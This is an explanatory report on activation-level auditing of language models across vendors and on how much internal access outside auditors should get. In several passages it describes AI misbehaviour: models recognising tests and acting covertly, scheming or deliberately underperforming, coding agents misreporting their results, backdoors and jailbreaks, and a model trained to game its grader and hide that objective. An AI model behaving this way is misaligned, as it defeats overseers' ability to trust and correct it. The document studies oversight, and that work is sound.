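# Whether outside auditors can examine the internals of language models from different vendors

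## What an activation-level audit is and what access it needs

Large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini come from a handful of vendors, the companies that train the models and offer them to others. These vendors do most of the safety testing themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside assessors mostly work from the public product and public documents. A hospital buying a model, or a regulator responsible for several, may want more than that. Could one independent body look inside the models of competing vendors and say whether they are safe?

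In an activation-level audit, an organisation separate from the vendor tests what a model writes and also reads or alters its activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. This is one part of frontier AI auditing, which Brundage and colleagues define as verifying a vendor's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. That broader work covers staff interviews and governance records as well as the model.

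### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length d is the same throughout the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds what it has computed to the vector it received. Each token therefore has a slightly revised vector after every layer, and these vectors are the activations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token conversation produces about 147 million activation values.

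After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks the next token according to them, appends it to the text and runs again.

Several quantities in this process are easy to confuse, and vendors guard some of them much more closely than others. The weights are the numbers in each layer's matrices, set during training. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Activations are specific to each input and change with it. A gradient is a derivative that measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a harmful reply, would rise or fall if one slightly changed each weight or activation. Token probabilities describe only the last step, the choice of the next token.

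The chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is text generated token by token like the rest of the output. Vendors often show users only a summary of it. Access to the raw version gives an auditor more of the model's text but none of its activations.

### The tools

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for one property, for instance whether a reply contains a lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the most familiar version, the linear probe, as a logistic regression on the activations at a single layer and token. The score is

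w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights (one for each number in h) and b is a constant. The probe flags the text when the score exceeds a threshold τ. In a toy model with d = 3, suppose h = (1, 0.4, 2), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 2 − 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 1.6, and a threshold of 1 would produce a flag.

To find w and b, a researcher runs labelled examples through the language model, saves the activations and fits the classifier to them, without changing the language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes of several designs to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic linear version averages w·h over all the tokens in a prompt. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation. An auditor needs to send in text they choose and read back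 the activations from at least one layer, but doesn't need a copy of the weights.

A probe covers only the property in its labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to start with. It is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + c

Here c is a constant vector, and for any given activation most of the strengths f are zero. The features with nonzero strengths are the active ones. People, or another model, then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name such as "legal obligation". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this later naming with tools that produce English directly. Training the autoencoder requires many activations from the layer being studied.

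Steering changes activations where the other tools read them. The auditor picks a direction v, often by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a matched prompt that differs in a single respect, and adds it while the model is running. The form that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* is

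h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

so that α sets the size of the push relative to the activation's own length. A negative α pushes the other way. What comes back is a changed reply, to compare with the unchanged one. This requires an interface that lets the auditor write to the activations in the middle of a run. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls such interfaces steerable endpoints. The organisation wants them mainly for countering evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

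The newest of the four is the activation verbaliser, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built theirs as half of a pair called a natural language autoencoder. Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the slot where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the original, on the reasoning that text must contain much of what an activation encodes if the activation can be rebuilt from it. The trained pairs accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, but the texts can still contain false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places activation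 oracles in the same family. These models answer an auditor's typed questions about an activation.

Verbalisers take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, and the finished tool writes around 500 tokens about each activation. Auditors therefore apply it only to selected tokens in a long transcript.

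| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation, or an average over many tokens | A score for one property | Reading activations at one or more layers, on text the auditor chooses |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features and their strengths | A large stock of activations for training, then reading |
| Steering | A direction and a strength | A changed reply | Writing to activations during a run |
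| Activation verbaliser | An activation, sometimes with a question | A description or an answer in words | Reading activations; also the weights, unless the vendor supplies a finished verbaliser |

### Kinds and levels of access

The usual terms for an auditor's access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some signals or controls, such as token probabilities, the raw chain of thought or a version of the model with fewer safeguards. With white-box access, the auditor can work with weights, activations or gradients. All four tools in the table require white-box access.

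Auditors can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any analysis they like through an interface without obtaining the weights. Vendors and researchers have proposed several ways to provide it, including secure enclaves, which are hardware that keeps data encrypted even while processing it.

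Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the vendor trained and deployed the model, including source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor could have either this information or the model's activations without the other.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turned these ideas into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies what access to the model, what information about it and how much time evaluators get. They intended the levels to clarify the word "appropriate" in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, vendors should grant outside evaluators appropriate access, but the Code doesn't define the term.

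| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; checkpoints from training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse; raw chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities of tokens; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to the filters |
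| Training data | Topics left out, dual-use topics kept in, areas that safety training covered | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the vendor curated them |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software around the agent |
| Internal tests | Short statements about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
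| Safeguards | List of measures, filter design, performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

On this scheme, an activation-level audit requires AL3 access, though the levels are less settled than they look in the table. Charnock and colleagues treat raw chain of thought as black-box access and grant it at AL1. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts raw chain of thought at AL2, together with partial access to selected activations. Charnock and colleagues also classify activations differently within their own paper. Their list of access depths puts viewing neuron activations under grey-box access,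 but their levels grant activations only at AL3.

Hurel and colleagues also distinguish reading a model's internals from writing to them, which is more useful for choosing tools than the level numbers are. A probe needs only read access, perhaps at a single layer, while steering needs write access. If an agreement specified access only as "AL2", the auditor would not know whether even a probe was possible.

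### From a claim to a report

Suppose a vendor states that its coding agent does not lie to users about the work it has done. The auditor first has to define "lie" precisely enough to test. One workable definition is Hollinsworth and colleagues' "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output, if the model says it once a pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Under the first condition, the vendor's claim becomes something like "the agent does not report the opposite of what its own tool results show". The definition excludes statements that are true but misleading, so the audit will not cover them.

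In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) first choose the property, then choose a measure of the auditor's success, and only then design the probe. This order guards against choosing a property just because the tool detects it well.

Next the auditor specifies the exact version to be audited, including the weights, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings, since a change in any of these can change the behaviour or the activations. An auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy of the model the tool was built for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises this problem for verbalisers and notes that training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit.

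To collect activations, the auditor next assembles transcripts in which the agent reported honestly and others in which it did not, runs them through the fixed version and saves the vectors. Someone has to choose which layers and tokens to save, and the choice affects the result. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues found that probes for deception did no better than chance in early layers, performed best in the middle layers and did slightly worse towards the end. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. They also often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels out some of the differences between transcripts.

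Verbalisers are sensitive in the same way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested them on models trained to conceal a secret word. The baseline verbaliser was trained on activations from layer 24, but for six of these models it revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer. The word also appeared far more often in verbalisations from the very start of the model's turn than from anywhere else.

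The auditor then calibrates the probe by setting its threshold on one batch of transcripts and measuring its errors on another. The results can depend heavily on the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents with tools, replayed transcripts from a Gemini model through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and applied a probe for falsification to GLM's layer 27. The probe therefore measured how GLM represents Gemini's text, not Gemini's own internals. A transcript with falsification outscored one without it about 98% of the time. But the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

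A verbaliser has no built-in threshold, so the auditor needs another way to judge its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser to look for signs that a model treated its situation as a test. When they ran it on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, it flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. They took that 4% as an approximate noise floor.

Even a well-calibrated probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies lying, such as a transcript full of failed software tests, so the auditor also needs a causal test. In the coding example, the auditor could subtract the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the agent's reports change, then repeat the test with a random direction of the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a rhyme. Their verbaliser indicated that Claude Opus 4.6, at the end of a line about grabbing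 a carrot, was already set to finish the couplet with "rabbit". They edited the verbaliser's description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

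Another causal test is patching, in which the auditor copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B with short questions about policy texts. Yoo corrupted each question, restored the state from the uncorrupted version at one layer and token, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. For questions about whether a rule obliges or permits, the correct answer recovered modestly at layers 7 and 8, but rewording the prompt changed the result. For questions about who holds authority, no layer passed. The finding is much narrower than a list of readable feature names would suggest.

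The audit ends with a report. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of assurance (how much certainty an audit of that depth can give), with a redacted version for the public where necessary. They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold, because a new version of the model can make it misleading within days or weeks. For the coding agent, the conditions would include the model version and the types of task in the test transcripts. The report should list the error rates at the chosen threshold alongside these conditions.

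Auditors who use evidence from a model's internals must also show that each item is relevant to the finding it supports. Yoo had a small language model write audit reports from packages of internal evidence, and in one condition he substituted evidence from a different case without telling it. In 39 of 60 reports, the model interpreted the policy text largely correctly but relied heavily on unrelated evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A human auditor might do better, but someone who reads only the finished report could not easily tell whether they had.

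### The same audit at three vendors

An auditor covering three vendors can keep the same claim and many of the same test transcripts, but has to repeat most of the remaining work for each model. The models differ in number of layers, vector length and training, so the w that picks out falsehoods in one is meaningless in another. The auditor therefore has to choose a layer and fit a probe for each model. Scores from separate probes are also on different scales. To compare vendors, the auditor would set each probe's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on comparable honest transcripts, then report how much each probe catches at that threshold.

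Verbalisers make it more expensive to audit models from several vendors, since each verbaliser begins as a copy of the model it describes. With three vendors, each would have to hand over its weights, or train its own verbaliser and let the auditor check it. Related models from one vendor can sometimes share a verbaliser. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbaliser can be used on light fine-tunes of its original model without retraining, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model in the study.

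Access also varies between vendors. Goyal and colleagues ran one lie-detection audit on four models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They could examine the reply text, then the word probabilities, then the hidden layers of each model, because all four are open and anyone can download the weights. With closed models, each vendor decides what to share. One might return activations from every layer, another from a few selected layers, and a third nothing beyond token probabilities. The auditor could still examine the first model in depth, but could rank all three only on tests that the third vendor allowed.

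## Three views on what outside auditors should be allowed to examine

Researchers and vendors disagree about whether each vendor should keep deciding what auditors can see. Some researchers argue that a rigorous audit requires access to a model's internals. Others say auditors should judge a model by its behaviour and ask for more access only when that leaves a question unanswered. Vendors increasingly offer outsiders more access than the public gets, but want to tailor that access to each assessment and keep a say in the terms.

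### The case for opening up the internals

Casper and colleagues started the debate in its present form in 2024. Governments were beginning to call for AI audits, often without specifying what the auditors should see, and companies had already lobbied to keep access narrow. In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways, such as input/output testing, to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They compare a black-box auditor to someone evaluating software without reading or changing its code.

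Much of their argument rests on the number of possible inputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter, so black-box testing is unreliable at finding failures that the usual test sets miss. These failures include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular ten-digit number. An auditor who sent a million prompts, each with a different number, would have a one in ten thousand chance of hitting it. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely and search in that direction, though the search may still miss the trigger.

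Black-box results can also mislead auditors about the behaviour they do observe. If a product refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the reply. A hiring system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A vendor that knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

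Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to change a model as well as read it. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can bring out capabilities that it has but doesn't show. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test what a thief could get it to do. They also point out that surviving a white-box attack is better evidence of safety than surviving a black-box one, because the attacker had more access to the model. Finally, they want auditors to see documentation and training data, so that auditors can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

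*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reaches a milder conclusion than its title might suggest. It says that people who want more scrutiny should grant more access, but it doesn't ask for white-box access in every audit. It also says that auditors should disclose what access they had and what methods they used, because otherwise nobody can interpret the results.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an updated, narrower version of the argument in May 2026 with AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It deals only with loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. It also adds a concern about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that has this ability and can deceive could behave well throughout the audit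 and differently once in use. There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In a joint project by Apollo and OpenAI, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed its reasoning about being tested.

Auditors can catch some of this by reading the raw chain of thought, where models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Safety training may also stop a model from expressing a bad goal while leaving the goal's internal representation in place. Apollo and AVERI argue that activations are harder than outputs to suppress through training. They therefore want auditors to have access to activations by default wherever there is good reason to suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance, even if the model rarely mentions being tested.

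They go further and say that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This assumption is more a precaution than a finding, since the evidence they cite comes from particular models and tests.

They make three recommendations:

1. Outside evaluators should get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations.
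2. If a vendor uses steering to make its model less aware of being tested, it should give outside evaluators an endpoint that does the same job.
3. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever the vendor's own evaluators used, unless the vendor can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

The third recommendation, access parity, is the most far-reaching, because the vendor has to justify every gap between what its own staff and outsiders can do. A weakness for auditors who work across vendors is that parity depends on what each vendor does internally. Anthropic has used steering of this kind on its Claude models, so it would have to offer outside evaluators the same facility. A vendor that never looked at its models' activations would not have to offer any such access, so parity on its own could reward vendors for investigating less. Only the minimum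 standard would give an auditor the same tools at both companies.

Apollo has a stake in whether auditors get the access it asks for. It says it works on pre-release evaluations with all the frontier vendors, so it would be among the first to use that access.

### The case for judging models by their behaviour

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access and that any further access needs a reason. They weigh three constraints on an audit: companies want to protect trade secrets, opening up models and datasets creates security and privacy risks, and auditors have limited money and expertise, so they need access they can use efficiently.

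Their most interesting argument is that auditors can definitively attribute black-box evidence to the AI system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. If the coding agent from the earlier example tells a user that all the tests passed just after its own tool reported a failure, the transcript shows the agent misleading the user. A high score from a lie-detecting probe shows this only if the probe really measures lying. A flaw in the training data is weaker evidence still, because the model may not have learned it.

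Black-box tests also work on any architecture, so an auditor can use a standard test on quite different systems and doesn't have to rebuild the audit when a vendor changes its training methods. Because the tests take fewer resources to run, auditors can repeat them continually and on a large scale. They can also test a model before release and in situations that haven't come up yet.

Some rules are also specifically about behaviour. Cen and Alur use New York City's Local Law 144 as a case study. It requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year after. The audit must test for disparate impact, meaning that a tool's results disadvantage some groups more than others. An auditor can measure this from the tool's decisions alone, though examining its internal computations may help explain a disparity.

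#### How much further access to ask for

Cen and Alur determine what "further access" an auditor needs by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a default assumption and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. The default assumption corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. Once the parties agree on the hypothesis and the error rates they can tolerate, they can use statistics to work out what evidence the auditor needs, and therefore what access.

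Much depends on the default assumption. For example, suppose a vendor claims that its coding agent misreports results in fewer than 1% of tasks. The auditor runs 300 independent tests and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the default assumption.

If the claim is presumed false, the agent must complete all 300 tests without a false report for the claim to count as proven. An agent that lied in exactly 1% of tasks would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, which is just under the limit.

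If the claim is presumed true, the auditor needs at least seven false reports to overturn it. An agent whose false-report rate is exactly 1% would produce seven or more about 3.3% of the time, and six or more about 8% of the time. With one to six false reports, the verdict therefore depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

This calculation assumes that the 300 tests are fair samples of real use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption, and running 3,000 tests instead would not solve the problem. Cen and Alur's comparison with the American car industry, where regulators test vehicles for safety and emissions, supports both sides of the argument over behavioural tests. In 2015 US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. But researchers had first noticed the problem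 by measuring exhaust fumes on the road, which was also a test of behaviour, though a more realistic one. A defender of behavioural auditing could fairly reply to Apollo that auditors should fix artificial tests by making them more realistic.

#### Comparing vendors

An auditor responsible for several vendors may also prefer to test behaviour because the results can be compared across models. If three agents attempt the same 300 tasks, the auditor can directly compare the share of each agent's reports that are false. Scores from separate probes can't be compared this way because they aren't in the same unit.

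The comparison requires equal conditions, which are harder to arrange now that models act as agents. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, evaluators increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, its tools and the software around it, how they drew out its capabilities, what resources it had, and how they validated the results, so that others can check performance "in a comparable way". Two problems remain even when all of these are held equal. One vendor's product may have a filter in front of the model while another's does not, as Casper and colleagues would point out. One agent may also recognise the tasks as tests more often than another, in which case equal scores would not mean equal honesty.

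Vendors' guidance also describes safety testing in terms of behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing valid tests of capabilities and safeguards. This guidance shows how central behavioural testing still is, but it doesn't imply that evaluators should use only behavioural tests, and Anthropic uses activation tools on its own models. Anthropic also acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

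Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access isn't always sufficient. Auditors can't use it to learn what developers intended or whether they followed best practice, and it may not provide what someone needs to seek legal redress. They suggest supplementing it with grey-box access, such as token probabilities, and information from other sources, such as related open models. They think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor an audit to every system and also run it at scale.

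### The case for letting vendors set the scope

OpenAI's documents give the clearest account of the vendors' position. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives assessors models that it intends to release or that are ready for release, and it grants deeper access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, some assessors tested versions with and without safeguards, and several read the chain of thought directly. OpenAI says that reading it let them identify cases of scheming or deliberate underperformance that they might otherwise have missed.

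In September 2026 OpenAI added a set of priorities and principles for outside assessment, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document starts with the safety claim, a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. Each claim is stated with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states what risk remains.

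OpenAI wants assessors to check these cases at every stage, from training to external release. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the case, and whether training rewarded deception. Several organisations would each assess different parts, according to their expertise. To test safeguards, OpenAI proposes grey-box access, so that assessors can check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also wants authorised tests under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where they run.

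In the strongest version of this argument, an assessor's access should depend on the claim being examined. Someone testing whether a filter stops jailbreaks has no obvious use for activations from a given layer of the model, while someone checking whether training rewarded deception needs training records far more than a steerable endpoint. Giving both assessors full access would add risk without improving either assessment.

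The most serious of those risks is theft of the weights. A thief can run the model without the vendor's filters, and the vendor can't take the copy back. Each additional person or machine with access to the weights gives a thief another way to reach them. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses without being able to copy the weights. Apollo and AVERI suggest isolated evaluation environments, but say that researchers still have to work out the technical details. A vendor deciding about access today therefore can't assume that a solution exists.

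Trade secrets are a separate worry because they could leak even if the model's weights stay secure. Competitors could learn from a vendor's choice of training data or its use of computing power. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews what they write for confidentiality and factual accuracy before they publish.

Deep access also takes up the vendor's staff time and equipment. Anthropic once reported that working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic. OpenAI provides an example of a less demanding substitute. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks, because few organisations other than the major vendors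 could have repeated the experiments. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final procedure. Such a review relies on the vendor's own account of what it did, which is a real limitation if the auditor is also checking the vendor's honesty.

Finally, vendors want time to repair faults before anyone publishes them. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles provide for this and let the company request redactions. If an assessor finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards on biological weapons and publishes it the same day, everyone has the prompt before the vendor has a fix. For this reason, security researchers have long customarily warned software vendors privately before publishing. The argument is weaker when the finding is a misleading safety claim about a model already in use, because the vendor can correct the claim quickly and customers rely on it until then.

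#### Anthropic's version

Anthropic accepts some of these reasons but draws a different conclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported in September 2026 a pledge by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators this access. The company then explained its reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). It says it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So it shows this material to outside evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

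Anthropic, then, treats secrecy mainly as a reason to keep material from the public, and sees evaluators as a way to have that material checked without publishing it. It has started giving a team from METR what it calls "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that the company cannot veto what they publish.

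Giving evaluators the same access as employees is much more open than tailoring access to one assessment at a time. But it doesn't settle whether an evaluator can run a probe, since employees' permissions may differ widely. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

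#### The trouble with scoping

The obvious objection to vendor-scoped access is that the company under examination helps decide what the examiner sees. This can cause trouble even when the company acts in good faith. OpenAI says it wants assessors to find risks it may have missed, but it can hardly specify in advance what access they would need to find a risk it hasn't thought of. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar point about talking to staff, saying that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She and other researchers told NPR that OpenAI's first embedded assessments, which began in November, fall well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen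 the relationships over time.

A narrow scope can still include internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for the interpretability company Goodfire to analyse model internals as part of the same programme. But that work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Analysing a model's internals for its vendor is useful, but it is different from reporting on them independently.

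### Where they agree, and who has to justify access

These positions have more in common than the papers' titles suggest. All sides want auditors to run black-box tests. Casper and colleagues say that being able to query a model is useful, and they include black-box methods among the things a white-box auditor can do. Apollo and AVERI say that black-box evaluations have been valuable as a first assessment. No side thinks black-box tests are always enough. Cen and Alur list the tests' blind spots, and OpenAI has given assessors chains of thought because the final answers could have hidden what they were looking for. No side argues that auditors must take away a copy of the weights.

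They also roughly agree that the right access depends on the question. Apollo and AVERI let a vendor withhold a tool if it can show that the evaluators don't need it. Cen and Alur base access on the evidence needed to test a hypothesis. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives access "based on what each evaluation needs".

The three views differ mainly on who decides what the auditor may examine, and what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose the auditor of the coding agent asks for activations and the vendor refuses. Under access parity, if the vendor's own team had used activations to check the agent's honesty, the vendor would have to show that the auditor could do equally well without them. Cen and Alur would have the parties first fix the claim and the tolerable error rates, then ask whether behavioural tests could check the claim within those rates. If they couldn't, the auditor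 would have a case for more access. Under vendor-set scope, the refusal stands unless the auditor can persuade the vendor, but the auditor can report what it could not assess. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows that kind of disclosure.

The last of these views is the hardest to apply in an audit that covers several vendors. Each company could make a reasonable decision for its own assessment and still leave the auditor unable to compare the models in any depth. A common minimum level of access would avoid this, but companies would have to grant some access that a particular audit turns out not to need.

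Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on six questions. Experiments and engineering can do much to answer the first four. The last two concern the rules that vendors, governments and standards bodies have written so far.

1. Does access to internals find problems that behavioural tests miss? Apollo and AVERI's case depends on it. If realistic tests and a raw chain of thought catch nearly everything, activations add cost and risk for little return.
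2. How much confidence can a finding from inside a model justify? Cen and Alur doubt that such evidence is as conclusive as a transcript.
3. Do one auditor's tools work on every vendor's models, and if not, how much of the work can carry over?
4. Can vendors give access to internals without giving away the model? If they can, the strongest reason for keeping auditors out becomes much weaker.
5. What do contracts between vendors and auditors allow, both in what auditors may examine and in what they may publish?
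6. What do laws and audit standards require, and do any of them oblige a vendor to open up its models' internals to an outsider?

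## Whether access to internals finds problems that behavioural tests miss

Researchers can't score an auditor on flaws that nobody knows about, so they plant some. They train a model to have a bad habit and to deny having it, then give the model to people or AI agents who don't know what the habit is, and count how often these auditors find it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. Comparing auditors' success rates when they use different tools shows roughly how much each kind of access helps.

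In the auditing games so far, access to internals has helped less than Apollo's argument suggests. In the largest comparison, auditors did best with methods that only send the model text and read its replies. Activations have been most useful for detecting things a model doesn't write down, and the main example is the model recognising that it is being tested.

### A model with a secret motive

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Auditors examined a variant of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whose one hidden objective was to get high scores from the automated grader used in training, including by catering to the grader's supposed quirks. This objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking users for tips. To win, an auditor had to name the objective behind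 the habits, not just spot a few of them.

Three of the four human teams found the problem. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only an ordinary chat interface. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much examining activations contributed, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data.

A replay of the game with AI agents has the same ambiguity. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent a chat interface, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent guessed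 from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

In earlier rounds, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd habits back to the training data that caused them. This may not be possible in a real audit, since the harmful data could be extremely rare or there could be no specific data to blame. Anthropic later removed the auditor's access to the training data. An auditor using an activation verbaliser then named the motive 12 to 15% of the time, while auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

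This is the clearest case of activations alone revealing a motive, but it is a modest one. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the result comes from one model and from the company that built the tool.

### When text alone works better

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison. The researchers built 56 target models from Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are easy to notice, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in the right context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in each setup it had at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this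 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

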